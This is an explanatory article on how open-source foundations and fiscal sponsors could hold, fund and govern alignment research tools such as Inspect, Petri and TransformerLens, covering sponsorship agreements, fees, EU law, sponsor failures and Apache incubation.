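# Software foundations and fiscal sponsors as stewards of alignment research tools

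## Alignment research tools and the bodies that hold open-source software

Alignment research tools are shared software that researchers use to study or test whether AI models behave as intended. They include frameworks for running tests, collections of ready-made tests, programs that probe a model automatically, and libraries for examining a model's internals. Sets of test questions also count, although strictly they are data, not software. Most of these tools are open source, so anyone may read, run, change and redistribute the code.

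Organisations have looked after open-source software since the late 1990s. Well-known examples are the Apache Software Foundation, the Linux Foundation, NumFOCUS and the Python Software Foundation. They own names, receive donations and sign contracts for projects that would otherwise be just a code repository and a loose group of people, many of them volunteers. Alignment tools are a few years old, and the arrangements for maintaining them are much less settled.

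### What the tools do

An evaluation uses tasks and a scoring method to measure a capability or tendency of an AI model. The UK AI Security Institute, the British government's body for testing advanced AI, created Inspect, a framework for writing and running evaluations. The *Inspect* documentation divides an evaluation into three components. A dataset holds the samples, usually as a table that pairs each prompt with a correct answer or with guidance for the grader. Solvers send the prompt to the model, and may add a request to reason step by step, a round of self-criticism or a whole agent with tools. A scorer marks the output by comparing text or by asking a model to grade it. In the documentation's example, a character in a very short story moves a sweater to the pantry, and the model must say where she will look for it.

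Once someone has written such a test, running it on another company's model means changing one command-line option, which is a large part of the case for sharing a framework. METR, a nonprofit that tests frontier models, has built its own evaluation platform on Inspect and, in a comment published by the UK AI Security Institute, calls the framework central to its work.

Inspect Evals is a separate project that collects existing evaluations written for Inspect. The collection held more than 70 evaluations eight months after its publication, according to *Developing and Maintaining an Open-Source Repository* (2025), a paper on maintaining it.

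Petri automates audits of AI models for misaligned behaviour, such as deception, sycophancy or cooperation with harmful requests. One AI model, the auditor, simulates a scenario for the model under test. Another, the judge, scores the transcript for misaligned behaviour. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, launched Petri in October 2025 and has used it in the alignment assessment of every Claude model since Sonnet 4.5.

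According to the documentation page *Transformer Lens*, TransformerLens lets a researcher load an open language model, record its activations (the intermediate numbers the network computes on the way to its output), and edit or replace them while the model runs. If replacing one activation changes the answer, that part of the network probably helps determine the answer.

The safety datasets in the UK AI Security Institute's *Inspect Evals* catalogue include an honesty test, which checks whether models contradict their own beliefs under pressure to lie. The valuable part is the questions that apply the pressure, which can remain usable after any particular code that runs them is abandoned.

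### What an open licence leaves unsettled

Inspect is released under the MIT licence, according to the package page for the UK AI Security Institute's *inspect-ai 0.3.271* (2026). The licence is among the most permissive, allowing anyone to use, copy, modify, publish and sell the software as long as they keep the copyright notice. The copyright holders disclaim all liability if the software breaks. An older count in the *Inspect* entry on Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source projects, listed 286 forks, which are independent copies of the repository.

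The code is unlikely to disappear. But a fork copies the code as it stood on one day, and a working project includes more than code.

A maintainer has the authority and the duty to review changes, fix faults and release new versions. An open-source licence lets anyone edit their own copy, but it does not entitle them to have the edit accepted into the version that others install. According to the project page for Generality Labs' *inspect-evals 0.30.0* (2026), only pre-approved contributors may submit changes to the code, and outsiders who find a fault should raise an issue and upload logs that demonstrate it. Changes to evaluations need particular care because a small change to a scorer changes the scores, so two laboratories that quote results from the "same" test may have run different ones.

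The MIT licence deals with copyright and grants no trademark rights. If somebody published a version of Petri with a more lenient judge and still called it Petri, the licence would permit the change to the code, but the use of the name would be a matter for whoever held rights in it. People confuse licences with the organisations behind software even when nobody intends the confusion. The Apache Software Foundation's *FY2026 Annual Report* (2026) counts 456 email threads to its security team, 16% of the total, from people who had found the Apache License on a device and were puzzled by it. Most of them were asking about software that Apache had no part in making.

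Contracts are a harder problem because a repository is not a legal person and cannot hire a developer, rent a server or open a bank account. Without an organisation, an individual does these things in their own name and carries the risk. BSSw's *NumFOCUS a fiscal sponsor of scientific software*, an article for research programmers, notes that even accepting a cheque as a project rather than as an individual changes the relationship between funder and contributor. Legal status lets a project hire people, insure events and own trademarks and copyrights, though the article adds that nearly every such asset brings a liability.

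Finally, someone has to pay for upkeep, which in this field means keeping pace with new models. Until version 3.0, TransformerLens developers had to reimplement every model family inside the library before anyone could study it there. Larson (2026), in *TransformerLens 3.0*, calls this the project's biggest pain point and reports that support for new models lagged behind the field. Version 3.0, which took more than a year to design and code, instead wraps each model's original implementation. It covers 48 architectures, compared with about two dozen model families in version 2.0. In its *Inspect Evals* proposal on the funding site Manifund, Arcadia Impact asked for $50,000 just to keep the project operating while it looked for a broader set of funders.

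Larson's announcement also describes how TransformerLens changed lead developers. The previous lead needed to step back. Larson, who knew him from an earlier job and had begun contributing in autumn 2025, became primary maintainer in February 2026, and the release came out in April. The handover went well, but it depended on the previous lead happening to know someone able and willing to take over.

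A steward is the organisation that holds a project's assets and is answerable for its continuity, whether or not it writes the code. Its jobs follow from the gaps that the licence leaves:

- making sure that somebody has the authority and the duty to review changes and release new versions;
- holding the name, along with things like the web domain and the accounts through which users get the software;
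- signing contracts, employing people where there are any to employ, and carrying the liabilities;
- receiving money and paying for upkeep;
- finding new maintainers when the old ones leave, or closing the project in an orderly way.

A steward does not have to do all of this itself. For instance, it can leave review entirely to the maintainers and step in only when none are left.

### Foundations, fiscal sponsors and nonprofits that write their own tools

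Several kinds of organisation can be a steward, and people use the names for them loosely.

A *software foundation* is a nonprofit that hosts several open-source projects and provides them with legal, financial and governance services. Each project usually has its own maintainers and technical plans.

A *fiscal sponsor* is a tax-exempt organisation that receives and manages money for a project that has no tax-exempt status of its own. The Python Software Foundation's *Fiscal Sponsorees* page describes the sponsor as lending its tax status and taking over cash flow, accounting, budgeting, insurance and legal support. This work doesn't require judgements about software, so a fiscal sponsor may serve theatre companies and community gardens as readily as software projects. A project could therefore get excellent bookkeeping from its sponsor but no help in settling a dispute between maintainers.

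An ordinary nonprofit that writes its own tools has a research or engineering programme and staff to run it. Generality Labs, the London nonprofit that maintains Inspect Evals, is an example. Such a nonprofit can be a good steward of the tools it maintains. Unlike a foundation, it has no standing offer to host other people's projects on published terms, and it has to balance a tool's needs against its other work.

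One organization can fill several roles at once. NumFOCUS is a software foundation that hosts projects through fiscal sponsorship. The Python Software Foundation looks after the Python language, acts as fiscal sponsor to other groups and employs developers.

None of these forms guarantees *neutrality*, which means that no single company or funder can decide a project's direction, name or licence alone. A nonprofit with one large donor may be less neutral than a trade body with twenty members who disagree. Neutrality matters for most software because competitors hesitate to build on something a rival controls. Alignment tools also need it because they are used to judge companies' products, and a company that tests its own models with its own tool may have trouble convincing others of the results, even if it is honest. Anthropic said it handed Petri's development to the nonprofit Meridian Labs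 to keep the tool independent of any AI laboratory, so that others would see the results as neutral and credible.

### Two tax statuses

American nonprofits take their labels from the tax code, and two sections matter here. Section 501(c)(3) covers charities. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income, and in return the charity must serve the public and may not operate for the private benefit of its insiders or particular companies. Section 501(c)(6) covers trade associations, which may serve the common interests of their members. Neither kind pays income tax on its ordinary activities, but a gift to a trade association does not count as a charitable donation. Member companies can often deduct their dues as a business expense instead.

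The choice between a charity and a trade association affects who can easily fund a project. Companies usually have no preference. A private charitable foundation can fund work at a trade association, but US law then requires it to supervise how the association spends the money. It doesn't have that duty when it gives to a public charity, so maintainers who rely on philanthropic grants have some reason to prefer a 501(c)(3) host. Neither legal status determines who controls a project, since a charity can depend on one donor and an association can spread votes across many members.

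### Four established bodies

The Apache Software Foundation grew out of the group behind the Apache web server in 1999. It aims to provide software for the public good through community-led development. It is a 501(c)(3) membership corporation whose members are individuals elected for their work, and it compares their role to that of shareholders. The members, who numbered 1,188 in fiscal 2026, elect a board of nine. That year Apache reported 302 projects and 10,225 committers, the people whom a project trusts to change its code directly. Most of the projects are infrastructure for data and web services, but the range is widening. The *ASF Plus One Newsletter* (2026) for August announced full project status for Sourcelume, which helps AI developers document the sources of training data and the terms on which they may use it.

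The Linux Foundation began in 2000 as Open Source Development Labs, which promoted the Linux operating system, and merged with the Free Standards Group in 2007. Wikipedia's *Linux Foundation* article lists it as a 501(c)(6) organization. It belongs to its corporate members much as Apache belongs to individuals, and it had 2,126 members in 2025. In the Linux Foundation's *Annual Report 2025* (2025), its board chair describes its purpose as providing a nonprofit, neutral home where companies can collaborate. The report counts nearly 1,500 project communities, but this figure isn't directly comparable with Apache's 302 because only 72% of them produce open-source software. Another 17% write standards, and the rest include open data and hardware designs. The Linux Foundation already hosts a good deal of AI infrastructure, including PyTorch, the library in which researchers build many of their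 models. Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI all have people on its board. With so many companies involved, no single one can easily control it. Shared control would be awkward for an alignment tool in a way that it isn't for a networking library, because some of the companies sharing control would also be the ones being tested.

NumFOCUS is the closest of the four to research. It is a 501(c)(3) public charity that promotes open practices in research, data and scientific computing. The *NumFocus* entry in datahut's directory of open-source projects dates its founding to 2012 and lists NumPy and pandas, two staples of scientific programming in Python, among its projects. According to its Ecosyste.ms profile, in a copy from August 2026, it has more than 65 tools. NumFOCUS is the legal entity for its sponsored projects, while affiliated projects get promotion, a community and access to some funding,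 according to its *Sponsored Projects* page.

The Python Software Foundation, founded in 2001, is a 501(c)(3) charity with the narrower purpose of promoting, protecting and advancing one programming language and its community. According to its *2024 PSF Annual Impact Report*, it holds the intellectual property rights to most Python releases, protects the trademarks and had 13 full-time staff. It also acted as fiscal sponsor to 20 groups. Most of the 20 on its current list are local user groups and conferences, and only five (Bandit, Jazzband, Pallets, the Python Packaging Authority and Twisted) develop or maintain software. The foundation also runs the Python Package Index, the public service from which researchers install the alignment tools Inspect and Inspect Evals, but it is not the steward of either one. Its sponsorship programme is closed to new requests.

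## The legal home: how a sponsor takes a project in

Developers who want a legal home for their project can found a nonprofit, which brings ongoing paperwork, or join an existing one. Joining usually means signing a fiscal sponsorship agreement. The template *Fiscal Sponsorship Agreement* from Software Freedom Conservancy, a New York charity founded in 2006, is a convenient example because it is public and only six pages long. It sets up *comprehensive sponsorship*, or Model A, in which the project legally becomes part of the sponsor. The sponsor employs the project's staff, signs its contracts and carries its liabilities.

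### Signing for a group that does not legally exist

An informal group of developers can't sign anything, so individual contributors sign on the project's behalf. On the day the agreement takes effect, they transfer all their rights and obligations under it to a committee and become its first members. They also give up any separate right to end the agreement, so a founder who later falls out with the others cannot take the project elsewhere alone.

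The committee needs at least three members and decides by simple majority, including on whom to add or remove. No two members may have close financial ties to the same organisation. Under the template, a close tie is an equity stake above 10%, or more than 32 paid hours a week for over 60 days. If a job change causes two members to break this rule, one of them has 60 days to resign before Conservancy removes a member.

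A small alignment tool could easily fail both tests. Two maintainers cannot fill three seats, and if both work at the same AI laboratory, only one of them may sit on the committee. Conservancy negotiates this part of the agreement with each project and tries to write down how the developers already make decisions. But the maintainers of a two-person library should probably expect to recruit an outsider or two before joining.

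The template also covers maintainers who disappear. If Conservancy cannot reach a majority of the committee for 60 days, or the committee stays below three members for that long, it may give 30 days' notice and then appoint new members from the project's community. TransformerLens found its current lead through a personal acquaintance of the previous one. An agreement like this would have given a sponsor the authority to look for a successor, but could not have guaranteed that anyone would be willing to do the work.

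### What passes to the sponsor, and who can spend it

From the effective date, Conservancy has ultimate responsibility for the project's money, contracts, events and public information, and handles all of them in its own name. The signatories declare that they have disclosed any outstanding liabilities, since Conservancy will become responsible for these too. Donations go into a separate fund for the project. Conservancy owns that fund and reports the money as its own income.

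The committee runs the technical side and decides what to buy. Neither the committee nor any maintainer can bind Conservancy to a contract without written authority, because the committee is not Conservancy's agent. If a maintainer wants to pay a contractor to repair the test suite, the committee votes, its representative tells Conservancy, and Conservancy signs the contract and pays the invoice. Software Freedom Conservancy's *Applying to Join Conservancy as a Member Project* assures projects that Conservancy will pay for what they ask, provided the expense is legitimate for a nonprofit and fits its mission.

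On paper, Conservancy also has the unilateral right to spend the fund in whatever way it judges closest to the project's purposes, a right accountants call variance power. It promises to consider donors' wishes but is not bound by them. Without variance power, it might have to record the money as held for another party. A funder who wants its money spent only on a named purpose (a restricted fund) would therefore do well to put that restriction in a separate grant agreement. NumFOCUS, by contrast, assures funders that it will meet the restrictions on every grant and donation to a project under its comprehensive model.

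Some assets can stay with their current owners. Conservancy will hold copyrights, trademarks and domain names for projects that want it to, but doesn't require projects to transfer them in order to join. A project could therefore have a sponsor, a bank balance and a committee while its domain name remained in one developer's personal account. If that developer left or forgot to renew the domain, the sponsor could do little.

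The sponsor may own work that people do after joining. New Media Rights, a legal clinic at California Western School of Law, warns research projects that their members may become the sponsor's employees, and that an employer typically owns what its employees create unless a written agreement says otherwise. This does limited damage to code under an open licence, because everyone can keep using it, but test questions that the project has never published don't have that protection.

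### What the sponsor has to supervise

Sponsors supervise projects mainly because a US charity can lose its tax exemption over what a sponsored project does. Under Conservancy's template, no money may go to political campaigns or improperly enrich private parties, and neither side may earmark revenue for attempts to influence legislation. For example, the maintainers of a safety tool could not raise money through Conservancy specifically to lobby for an AI bill. Conservancy also has the sole right to decide whether the project's code counts as free software. It says it will intervene in a project's activities only over the software licence or these charitable rules.

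If a project earns money from business unrelated to the charity's purposes, any tax on that income comes out of the project's fund, and Conservancy can order the project to stop that business if the amounts grow too large for a charity. These terms might apply to a library whose maintainers began selling private test runs to AI companies.

Sponsors supervise grants most closely. In its guide to managing grants, NumFOCUS tells projects not to submit applications, sign agreements or send reports to a funder themselves, because NumFOCUS is legally responsible for all three. It asks for at least two weeks to review an application. Projects should also expect to need the funder's approval before they change any budget category by more than 10%. Maintainers used to making quick, informal decisions may find this slow, but a sponsor that has promised a funder to use the money in a particular way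 has little choice.

### How a project leaves

Either side can end Conservancy's agreement on 60 days' written notice, as long as there is a successor to take the project. The successor must be another 501(c)(3) organisation that is not a private foundation (a charity typically funded by one donor). It must agree in writing to sponsor the project and supply proof of its tax status, and both sides must approve it. If they cannot agree on a successor, the committee gets another 60 days to search. After approval, Conservancy has 30 days to transfer the fund, the other assets and the liabilities.

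If no successor turns up, Conservancy may dispose of everything in any way that tax and charity law permits.

The successor that receives a project's assets cannot be an individual or a for-profit company, so an AI laboratory could not take the project's fund even if every maintainer worked there. Under the template's wording, a trade association such as the Linux Foundation would not qualify either, nor would a British government body such as the UK AI Security Institute. The maintainers can still leave with a copy of the code, but they cannot take the money or any name or domain they have signed over.

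### The lighter arrangement

In *grantor-grantee sponsorship*, or Model C, the project stays a separate entity. The sponsor takes in tax-deductible donations and passes them to the project as grants, under a written agreement on how the money will be used. The sponsor remains accountable for whether the project spends the money on a charitable purpose. Northeastern University School of Law's *Fiscal Sponsorships*, a guide from 2025, notes that some sponsors protect themselves by reimbursing expenses instead of paying in advance, which would be hard on two developers with no savings to cover those expenses.

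Ownership is the most obvious difference. Under Model A, the sponsor owns the project's assets, and the sponsor's board can redirect the work if it dislikes the project's direction. Under Model C, the project keeps its code, name and equipment, and the sponsor controls only the money it hasn't yet granted.

A Model A sponsor employs the project's staff. Under Model C, the project has to hire people itself or pay them as contractors, and deal with the resulting taxes.

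Liability also depends on the sponsorship model. According to NumFOCUS, the comprehensive model helps protect individual contributors from legal liability. But the project's assets belong to the sponsor, so they may suffer if the sponsor gets into financial trouble, according to the Northeastern University School of Law guide. Under Model C, developers bear more of their own legal risk but are less exposed to the sponsor's financial risk.

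Leaving is simpler under Model C because the sponsor doesn't own the project's name or employ its staff. Once the last grant is spent and reported on, the project can look for another sponsor. An agreement is still needed on where to send any money the sponsor has received from a funder but not yet passed on to the project.

Model C suits a project that already has a company or nonprofit behind it and lacks only the tax status. It helps an informal pair of developers less, because someone still has to receive the grant. If no organisation exists, one of the developers would probably receive it personally and owe the tax.

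### Which sponsors are taking projects

NumFOCUS offers both models. Its entry requirements would suit many alignment tools, since it wants software that advances scientific research and works with the scientific Python libraries researchers already use. A sponsored project also needs an open licence, more than one contributor, a public account of who decides what, a roadmap and a code of conduct. Project leaders must not be concentrated in a single institution, which would rule out a library run entirely from inside one AI company. NumFOCUS has suspended new applications until it finishes updating its financial and administrative systems, and it gives no date for this.

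The Python Software Foundation's arrangement resembles the comprehensive model. Its staff handle contracts with event sponsors, send invoices and renew liability insurance for the groups it hosts. As of August 2026, the foundation was still turning away new requests.

Software Freedom Conservancy offers Model A sponsorship and considers applications on a rolling basis. It accepts few projects and often refers applicants to other sponsors. The process takes many months, and dozens of applications are usually in progress. Conservancy generally excludes projects less than a year old. It puts members' needs ahead of applicants' emails, which it reasonably presents as a reason to join.

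Projects can also apply to sponsors that are less well known in the software world, and to a few that specialise in AI safety. Educopia's *Fiscal Sponsorship* describes a programme for libraries, archives and open knowledge projects that offers both models and is accepting applications. Applicants need at least $150,000 in annual revenue, with funds already committed. A tool with one large grant could meet that requirement one year and miss it the next. Its developers would also have to persuade Educopia that their work fits a mission centred on historically marginalised groups.

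### What a $200,000 grant buys

Sponsors generally charge a percentage of the money a project receives. The Northeastern guide puts typical fees at 10–15% for Model A and 4–9% for Model C, and warns that some sponsors charge on all revenue and others only on donations. Software Freedom Conservancy takes 10% of gross revenue. Its handbook page *Fiscal Sponsorship Agreement* (not the template of the same title) adds that it sometimes negotiates more from projects that run events, because they take the most staff time. Willison (2024) writes in *Things I’ve learned serving on the board of the Python Software Foundation* that the foundation usually takes 10% of donations.

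NumFOCUS charges every grant a fee of 15% of direct costs, which are what the project spends on its own work. If a funder pays $200,000 in total, $173,913 covers direct costs and $26,087 is the fee, or 13% of the total. If a funder refuses to pay overhead, NumFOCUS adds budget lines for its staff, accounting and software that come to the same amount.

For projects that join after June 2026, Educopia charges 15% of revenue under Model A and 10% under Model C. Social Good Fund, a general-purpose sponsor, charges American projects 8% and 6.5%, plus a $29 monthly fee that the figures below exclude.

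| Sponsor | Model | Fee on $200,000 | Left for the project |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| Software Freedom Conservancy | A | $20,000 | $180,000 |
| NumFOCUS | A or C | $26,087 | $173,913 |
| Educopia | A | $30,000 | $170,000 |
| Educopia | C | $20,000 | $180,000 |
| Social Good Fund | A | $16,000 | $184,000 |
| Social Good Fund | C | $13,000 | $187,000 |

Suppose the $200,000 is for a year's work by two people who maintain an interpretability library. If Model A at NumFOCUS were open, the pair would write the technical part of the application, and NumFOCUS would check the budget and submit everything. NumFOCUS would also sign the grant agreement, receive the money, draw up contracts for the two developers or put them on its payroll, track spending against the budget and file the financial reports. The developers would still have to write a narrative report. They would share $173,913, or just under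 $87,000 each, which would have to cover their pay and any payroll taxes, benefits, travel and computing.

Under Model C at Educopia, $180,000 would reach the project, and the two developers would need an organisation to receive it. They would have to run their own payroll or invoice that organisation, buy insurance, file its tax returns, sign their own cloud computing contracts and account to Educopia for the spending. Educopia's Model A fee is $10,000 higher, so Model C saves money only if they can do this extra work for less than $10,000, counting their own hours. Two programmers starting from nothing probably can't, or would do it badly. Model C would save them money if they already belong to a small nonprofit with a bookkeeper.

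Without a sponsor, a project's team would have to find a funder willing to pay individuals, or set up a charity and apply for tax exemption before a grant could start.

Sponsors also differ in how much help they provide for their percentage. Educopia's services include monthly and quarterly financial reports, tax filing, a review for the annual audit, and a monthly meeting with each of two teams. Code for Science & Society, another Model A sponsor, promises in its *Fiscal Sponsorship Fees* to answer a project's questions within one business day and to find a way to resolve them within three. Conservancy refers the smallest projects to Software in the Public Interest, which does less and takes 5%, or $10,000 on this grant.

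A low fee can fall short of what sponsorship costs, which the table doesn't show. Conservancy says its 10% fee does not cover its work for projects, so it raises other donations to fill the gap. Willison reports that the Python Software Foundation's fee also falls short, and the foundation bears the loss because helping these groups is part of its mission. A project that picks the lowest fee should therefore ask who covers the shortfall and how long they intend to do so.

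### What European law asks of a steward

A legal home can also bring duties that a loose group of developers never had. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/2847, sets security requirements for hardware and software on the European market. Most of the duties fall on manufacturers, but the Act places lighter ones on *open-source software stewards*. A steward is a legal person, other than a manufacturer, whose purpose is to give systematic and sustained support to the development of specific free and open-source products intended for commercial activities, and which ensures that those products remain viable.

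Article 24 requires a steward to adopt and document a cybersecurity policy that encourages developers to write secure code, handle vulnerabilities properly and report them voluntarily. The steward must cooperate with the national authorities that police product safety and show them the documentation on reasoned request. To the extent that it takes part in developing the software, it must report actively exploited vulnerabilities. It must also report severe incidents that affect the systems it provides for development, such as a break-in on its build servers. Stewards are exempt from the Act's administrative fines. Most of the Act applies from December 2027.

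Whether a research tool falls inside the category depends largely on the phrase "intended for commercial activities". The Act's recitals give two examples of such activities, integration into commercial services and into products that are sold. If a manufacturer builds a component into its own product and also regularly contributes to the component's code or pays for its upkeep, the recitals count that as a sign of commercial intention. A library that academics use to examine a model's activations, and that no company builds into anything it sells, should fall outside the category, while an evaluation framework at the core of a paid testing service could well fall inside it.

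The recitals' two examples don't clearly settle the case of a tool like Petri, which an AI company uses to audit its own models before release. The company doesn't ship the tool to customers, but the audits serve a commercial product. Datasets are easier to classify because a file of test questions without code is hard to describe as a software product, although the program that runs the questions might be one.

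An individual maintainer cannot be a steward, because the definition requires a legal person. A Model A sponsor, which holds the project and is responsible for it, fits the definition better than a Model C sponsor, which only forwards grants. American charities have had to work out how to reconcile these duties with their tax status. According to the Python Software Foundation's *PSF Meeting Minutes for Dec. 10, 2025* (2025), its security developer in residence had joined a sub-group on legal guidance about the Act for 501(c)(3) organisations, and was looking into whether such charities could feasibly take part in attestations, the Act's voluntary scheme for vouching for the security of open-source software.

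The security policy is modest work for an organisation with at least one security specialist, but a sponsor whose staff are all bookkeepers has to either hire someone or decline projects that companies build on.

### When the legal home fails

A sponsor can let its projects down without closing. The Python Software Foundation's *PSF Meeting Minutes for June 10, 2026* (2026) include a report by its finance manager on the months after a previous controller (the head of accounting) left. The finance manager had to recover or transfer access to more than 20 payment and finance platforms, some of which still sent login codes to the former controller's phone. She had finished the first round of financial reports for nine sponsored groups, including the Bay Area Python Association's first report since 2023. Twelve more were unfinished, including those for Bandit, Jazzband and the Python Packaging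 Authority, which all maintain software.

The minutes show no sign that anybody lost money. But a project that doesn't know its balance can't sensibly decide whether to hire, so the foundation's refusal of new groups looks prudent. NumFOCUS also stopped accepting new projects to repair its financial systems, and the Open Collective Foundation tried the same thing too late.

That foundation was a 501(c)(3) sponsor for more than 600 groups, many of them community organisations. A company with a similar name, Open Collective Inc., created the foundation and ran the online platform where the groups showed their income and spending. Strode (2024) announced on 28 February 2024 that the foundation would dissolve at the end of the year. It had tripled in size during the pandemic without building the systems to support that growth.

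In its email to the groups, Open Collective Foundation was more candid about money. It blamed the number of complex services it offered and the fees it paid to the platform company. In late 2023 it had stopped accepting groups to make time to fix its problems, but found that it could not afford the fixes. According to *The buyout*, a FOSDEM 2026 talk about the platform, the foundation and a sister organisation, Open Source Collective, together paid the company about $1.2 million in 2023. The speaker also thought it was a considerable risk for a charity to be so closely tied to a for-profit company.

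Groups could accept donations until 15 March, a little over two weeks after the announcement. They could have employees until 30 June, and had until 30 September to spend or transfer what they held. The foundation let them spend the money and close, spend it and move to a new sponsor, or transfer both the group and its funds to another charity. They could not keep the cash, for the same reason that a project leaving Conservancy cannot take its fund to a private company.

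The groups' money appears to have been safe. Open Collective Foundation told them that their funds were insured and that the balances on the platform were accurate. *An update from Open Collective Foundation’s Board of Directors* (Acuay and Westdijk, 2024) reported in October 2024 that many groups had formed their own charities or found new sponsors and that many others had ceased to operate, but it gave no numbers for either outcome. The Scarlet's *The See You Collective faces significant pause after closing of fiscal sponsor* reports that a student mutual-aid fund at Clark University had raised $7,920 and paid out $6,600 in December 2023 and January 2024, and then had to pause both collecting and distributing money.

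A software project in the same position would have kept its code, since closing a sponsor's accounts does not delete a public repository. The two developers in the example above would have almost immediately lost the ability to take donations, and would have had four months to find a new employer. Finding a new Model A sponsor in that time would be hard at the pace Conservancy describes. A sponsored project therefore has some reason to find out in advance which other sponsors would take it, and to keep its own record of what its sponsor holds for it.

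AI safety has had a case of its own, though it involved grants and not software. In 2023 Frontier Model Forum's *Announcing Chris Meserole as Executive Director and the New AI Safety Fund* introduced a fund of more than $10 million, mainly for research on new evaluations and on probing models for dangerous capabilities. The Forum is an industry body, whose members at the time were Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. The four companies put up the money along with several philanthropies and individual donors. They appointed the Meridian Institute to administer it, with an advisory committee of independent experts, company experts and experienced grantmakers. (The institute is a different organisation from Meridian Labs, which develops Petri.)

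The Meridian Institute later closed, and the Frontier Model Forum took over management of the fund. Grant money is easier to move than 600 groups with staff and contracts, and the Forum was an obvious organisation to take it, with a direct interest in keeping the fund going. But the fund pays researchers to build tests for frontier models, and the Forum is the trade body of companies that make those models. The advisory committee may limit how much this matters in practice, but the arrangement is still weaker than having an outside administrator between the companies and the people who write the tests.

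## How projects enter a foundation, prove themselves and are retired

Before taking on a project, a fiscal sponsor mainly checks that the work suits a charity and won't bring unmanageable liabilities. Apache also tests whether the people behind the project can run it themselves. Every newly accepted project starts as a "podling" in the Apache Incubator, a probation that usually lasts a year or two.

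Apache's board created the Incubator in October 2002, and at first it mostly checked the licences and ownership of donated code. According to the Apache Software Foundation's history of the Incubator, projects dominated by one company caused trouble in the mid-2000s, and the Incubator shifted its emphasis to building independent communities. The widely used data systems Kafka and Spark both entered Apache through the Incubator. Some people describe it as the place "where projects go to die", a description the history disputes.

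### Getting in

Developers who want to join first find a champion, an officer or member of the foundation who helps them write a proposal. They also look for mentors, usually two or three experienced Apache people willing to guide the project if it gets in. They post the proposal to a public mailing list, where anyone may question it, and revise it for a few days or longer. The Incubator's management committee then normally holds a vote, which stays open for at least 72 hours and passes by a majority. If the proposers change the text during the vote, they have to cancel the vote and start a new one.

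Reviewers care least about the technical description, according to the Apache Software Foundation's training lesson on proposals. They want to know who does the work, and they check this against the public repository. If a proposal mentions 200 contributors and a reviewer finds 11 people with commits in the past year, the inflated number hurts the proposal more than the true one would. Apache sets no minimum number of committers at entry, but it warns that incubation cannot rescue a project in which one person does nearly everything, because there is nobody to hand the work to.

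The lesson includes two invented projects. One is a workflow engine with 31 contributors from nine employers, and its most active contributor makes 22% of the commits. The advice is to apply now. The other is a machine-learning framework that a company developed privately for three years and released four months ago. It has 40,000 stars on GitHub, but all 12 contributors work for that company. The advice is to wait, because stars measure attention and outsiders have had little chance to see how the group works. An AI laboratory that had just released a popular auditing tool would probably get the same advice.

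Proposers must disclose who owns the code, which other software it depends on and under what licences, and who employs the committers, but they don't have to solve every problem before applying. A company that owns the code may need to sign a Software Grant, which gives Apache the rights it needs to distribute the code. The podling can work out the details after entry.

A podling's name is also provisional. The podling must complete a formal name search before it graduates, and some podlings change names before they leave. Petri, the auditing tool that Anthropic launched, would have some difficulty with this search because there is already an unrelated project called Apache Petri, whose report is listed in the Apache Software Foundation's *Board of Directors Meeting Minutes* (2026) for February.

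Foundations reject many proposals because they come too early. The Apache Software Foundation's guide to common problems, compiled from past discussions, starts with research prototypes that hardly anyone relies on outside the organisation where they began. It also lists code that outsiders cannot build or run independently because it is part of a company's larger private repository. Reviewers usually tell such projects to work in public for a while, attract a few outside contributors, and then reapply.

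### Probation and the release vote

A podling reports to the Incubator committee every month for its first three months and every quarter after that. It moves its discussions to public mailing lists and its code and website to services that Apache manages, so none of these depends on a developer's personal account.

The most concrete test is publishing a release. Under the Apache Software Foundation's incubation policy, the project's committee votes first, and at least three members must vote in favour, with more votes for than against. The Incubator committee must then approve the release, which takes another three votes in favour. The file name must contain the word "incubating", and the release must carry a notice that Apache has not yet fully endorsed the project.

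Two developers could complete this procedure with help from their mentors, who sit on the podling's committee. It is slow for a library whose developers are used to publishing a fix the same afternoon, but it ensures that several people have looked at each release before it goes out. According to the Incubator's history, podlings without regular releases often stalled.

### Graduation

To graduate, a podling needs what the Apache Software Foundation calls a diverse community. The foundation's graduation guide defines this as at least three legally independent committers, with no single company or other body vital to the project's success. The foundation's readiness checklist includes having at least three active members of the podling's committee from different organisations. Mentors and the Incubator committee still have to judge each case, because neither document is a rigid rule.

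If the podling's community and the Incubator committee both vote in favour, the board passes a resolution that makes it a top-level project with its own management committee. At its February 2026 meeting, the board did this for Gluten and Polaris, two data projects, naming 28 people to the first committee and 18 to the second. (A podling may instead join an existing Apache project, if that project's committee agrees and the software falls within its scope.)

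In fiscal 2026, the Apache Software Foundation accepted 10 projects into incubation as podlings, had 28 podlings in incubation, and promoted 11 to top-level projects. It also retired seven projects to the Attic, its archive for inactive projects. These numbers don't give a success rate, because many of the graduates will have entered in earlier years and the Attic takes established projects, not failed podlings. *Multi-Ecosystem Modeling of OSS Project Sustainability* (Ashok, Khan and colleagues, 2026) uses a longer record of 329 podlings, of which 223 had graduated, 69 had retired and 37 were still in incubation. About three quarters of those with a final outcome had graduated.

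Other foundations differ in when a project must meet their requirements. NumFOCUS requires a project to have leaders from more than one institution before it will sponsor it. Apache can admit a project that falls short of its diversity test and give it time and mentors to fix the problem, if reviewers believe there is a community to build on. LF AI & Data, the Linux Foundation's umbrella for AI projects, labels its projects as sandbox, incubation or graduated, so a prospective user can see roughly how established each one is.

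If the maintainers of a small alignment tool all work for the same employer, they would have to find outside leaders before NumFOCUS could sponsor the project. At Apache they could, in principle, do some of that recruiting after the project joined.

### Retirement and the Attic

When a podling retires, its developers have usually made the decision themselves. The Apache Software Foundation's retirement guide recommends a public discussion and a vote among the developers. The Incubator committee then confirms the decision by lazy consensus, meaning it passes unless somebody objects. Very occasionally, the committee decides on its own to retire a podling.

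The guide presents this as retiring the community, not its code. Apache closes the mailing lists, deletes the website and makes the repository read-only, with a file at the top announcing the retirement. Old releases stay in an archive, and the developers may continue the project elsewhere. However, if the podling never settled the copyright status of some code, Apache removes that code from its repository. A podling that puts off the copyright paperwork can therefore lose its public history at Apache as well as its place in the foundation.

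Retired top-level Apache projects go to the Apache Attic. A project's management committee can ask to move there, or the board can dissolve the committee and move the project. The Apache Software Foundation's *The Apache Attic* lists three signs that a project may be ready to retire: the committee cannot gather three votes for a release, there are no active committers, or the project no longer manages to report to the board. The Attic takes over formal responsibility for the project and keeps its resources readable. It does not fix bugs, publish releases or try to rebuild the community, but anyone may fork the code to continue the work.

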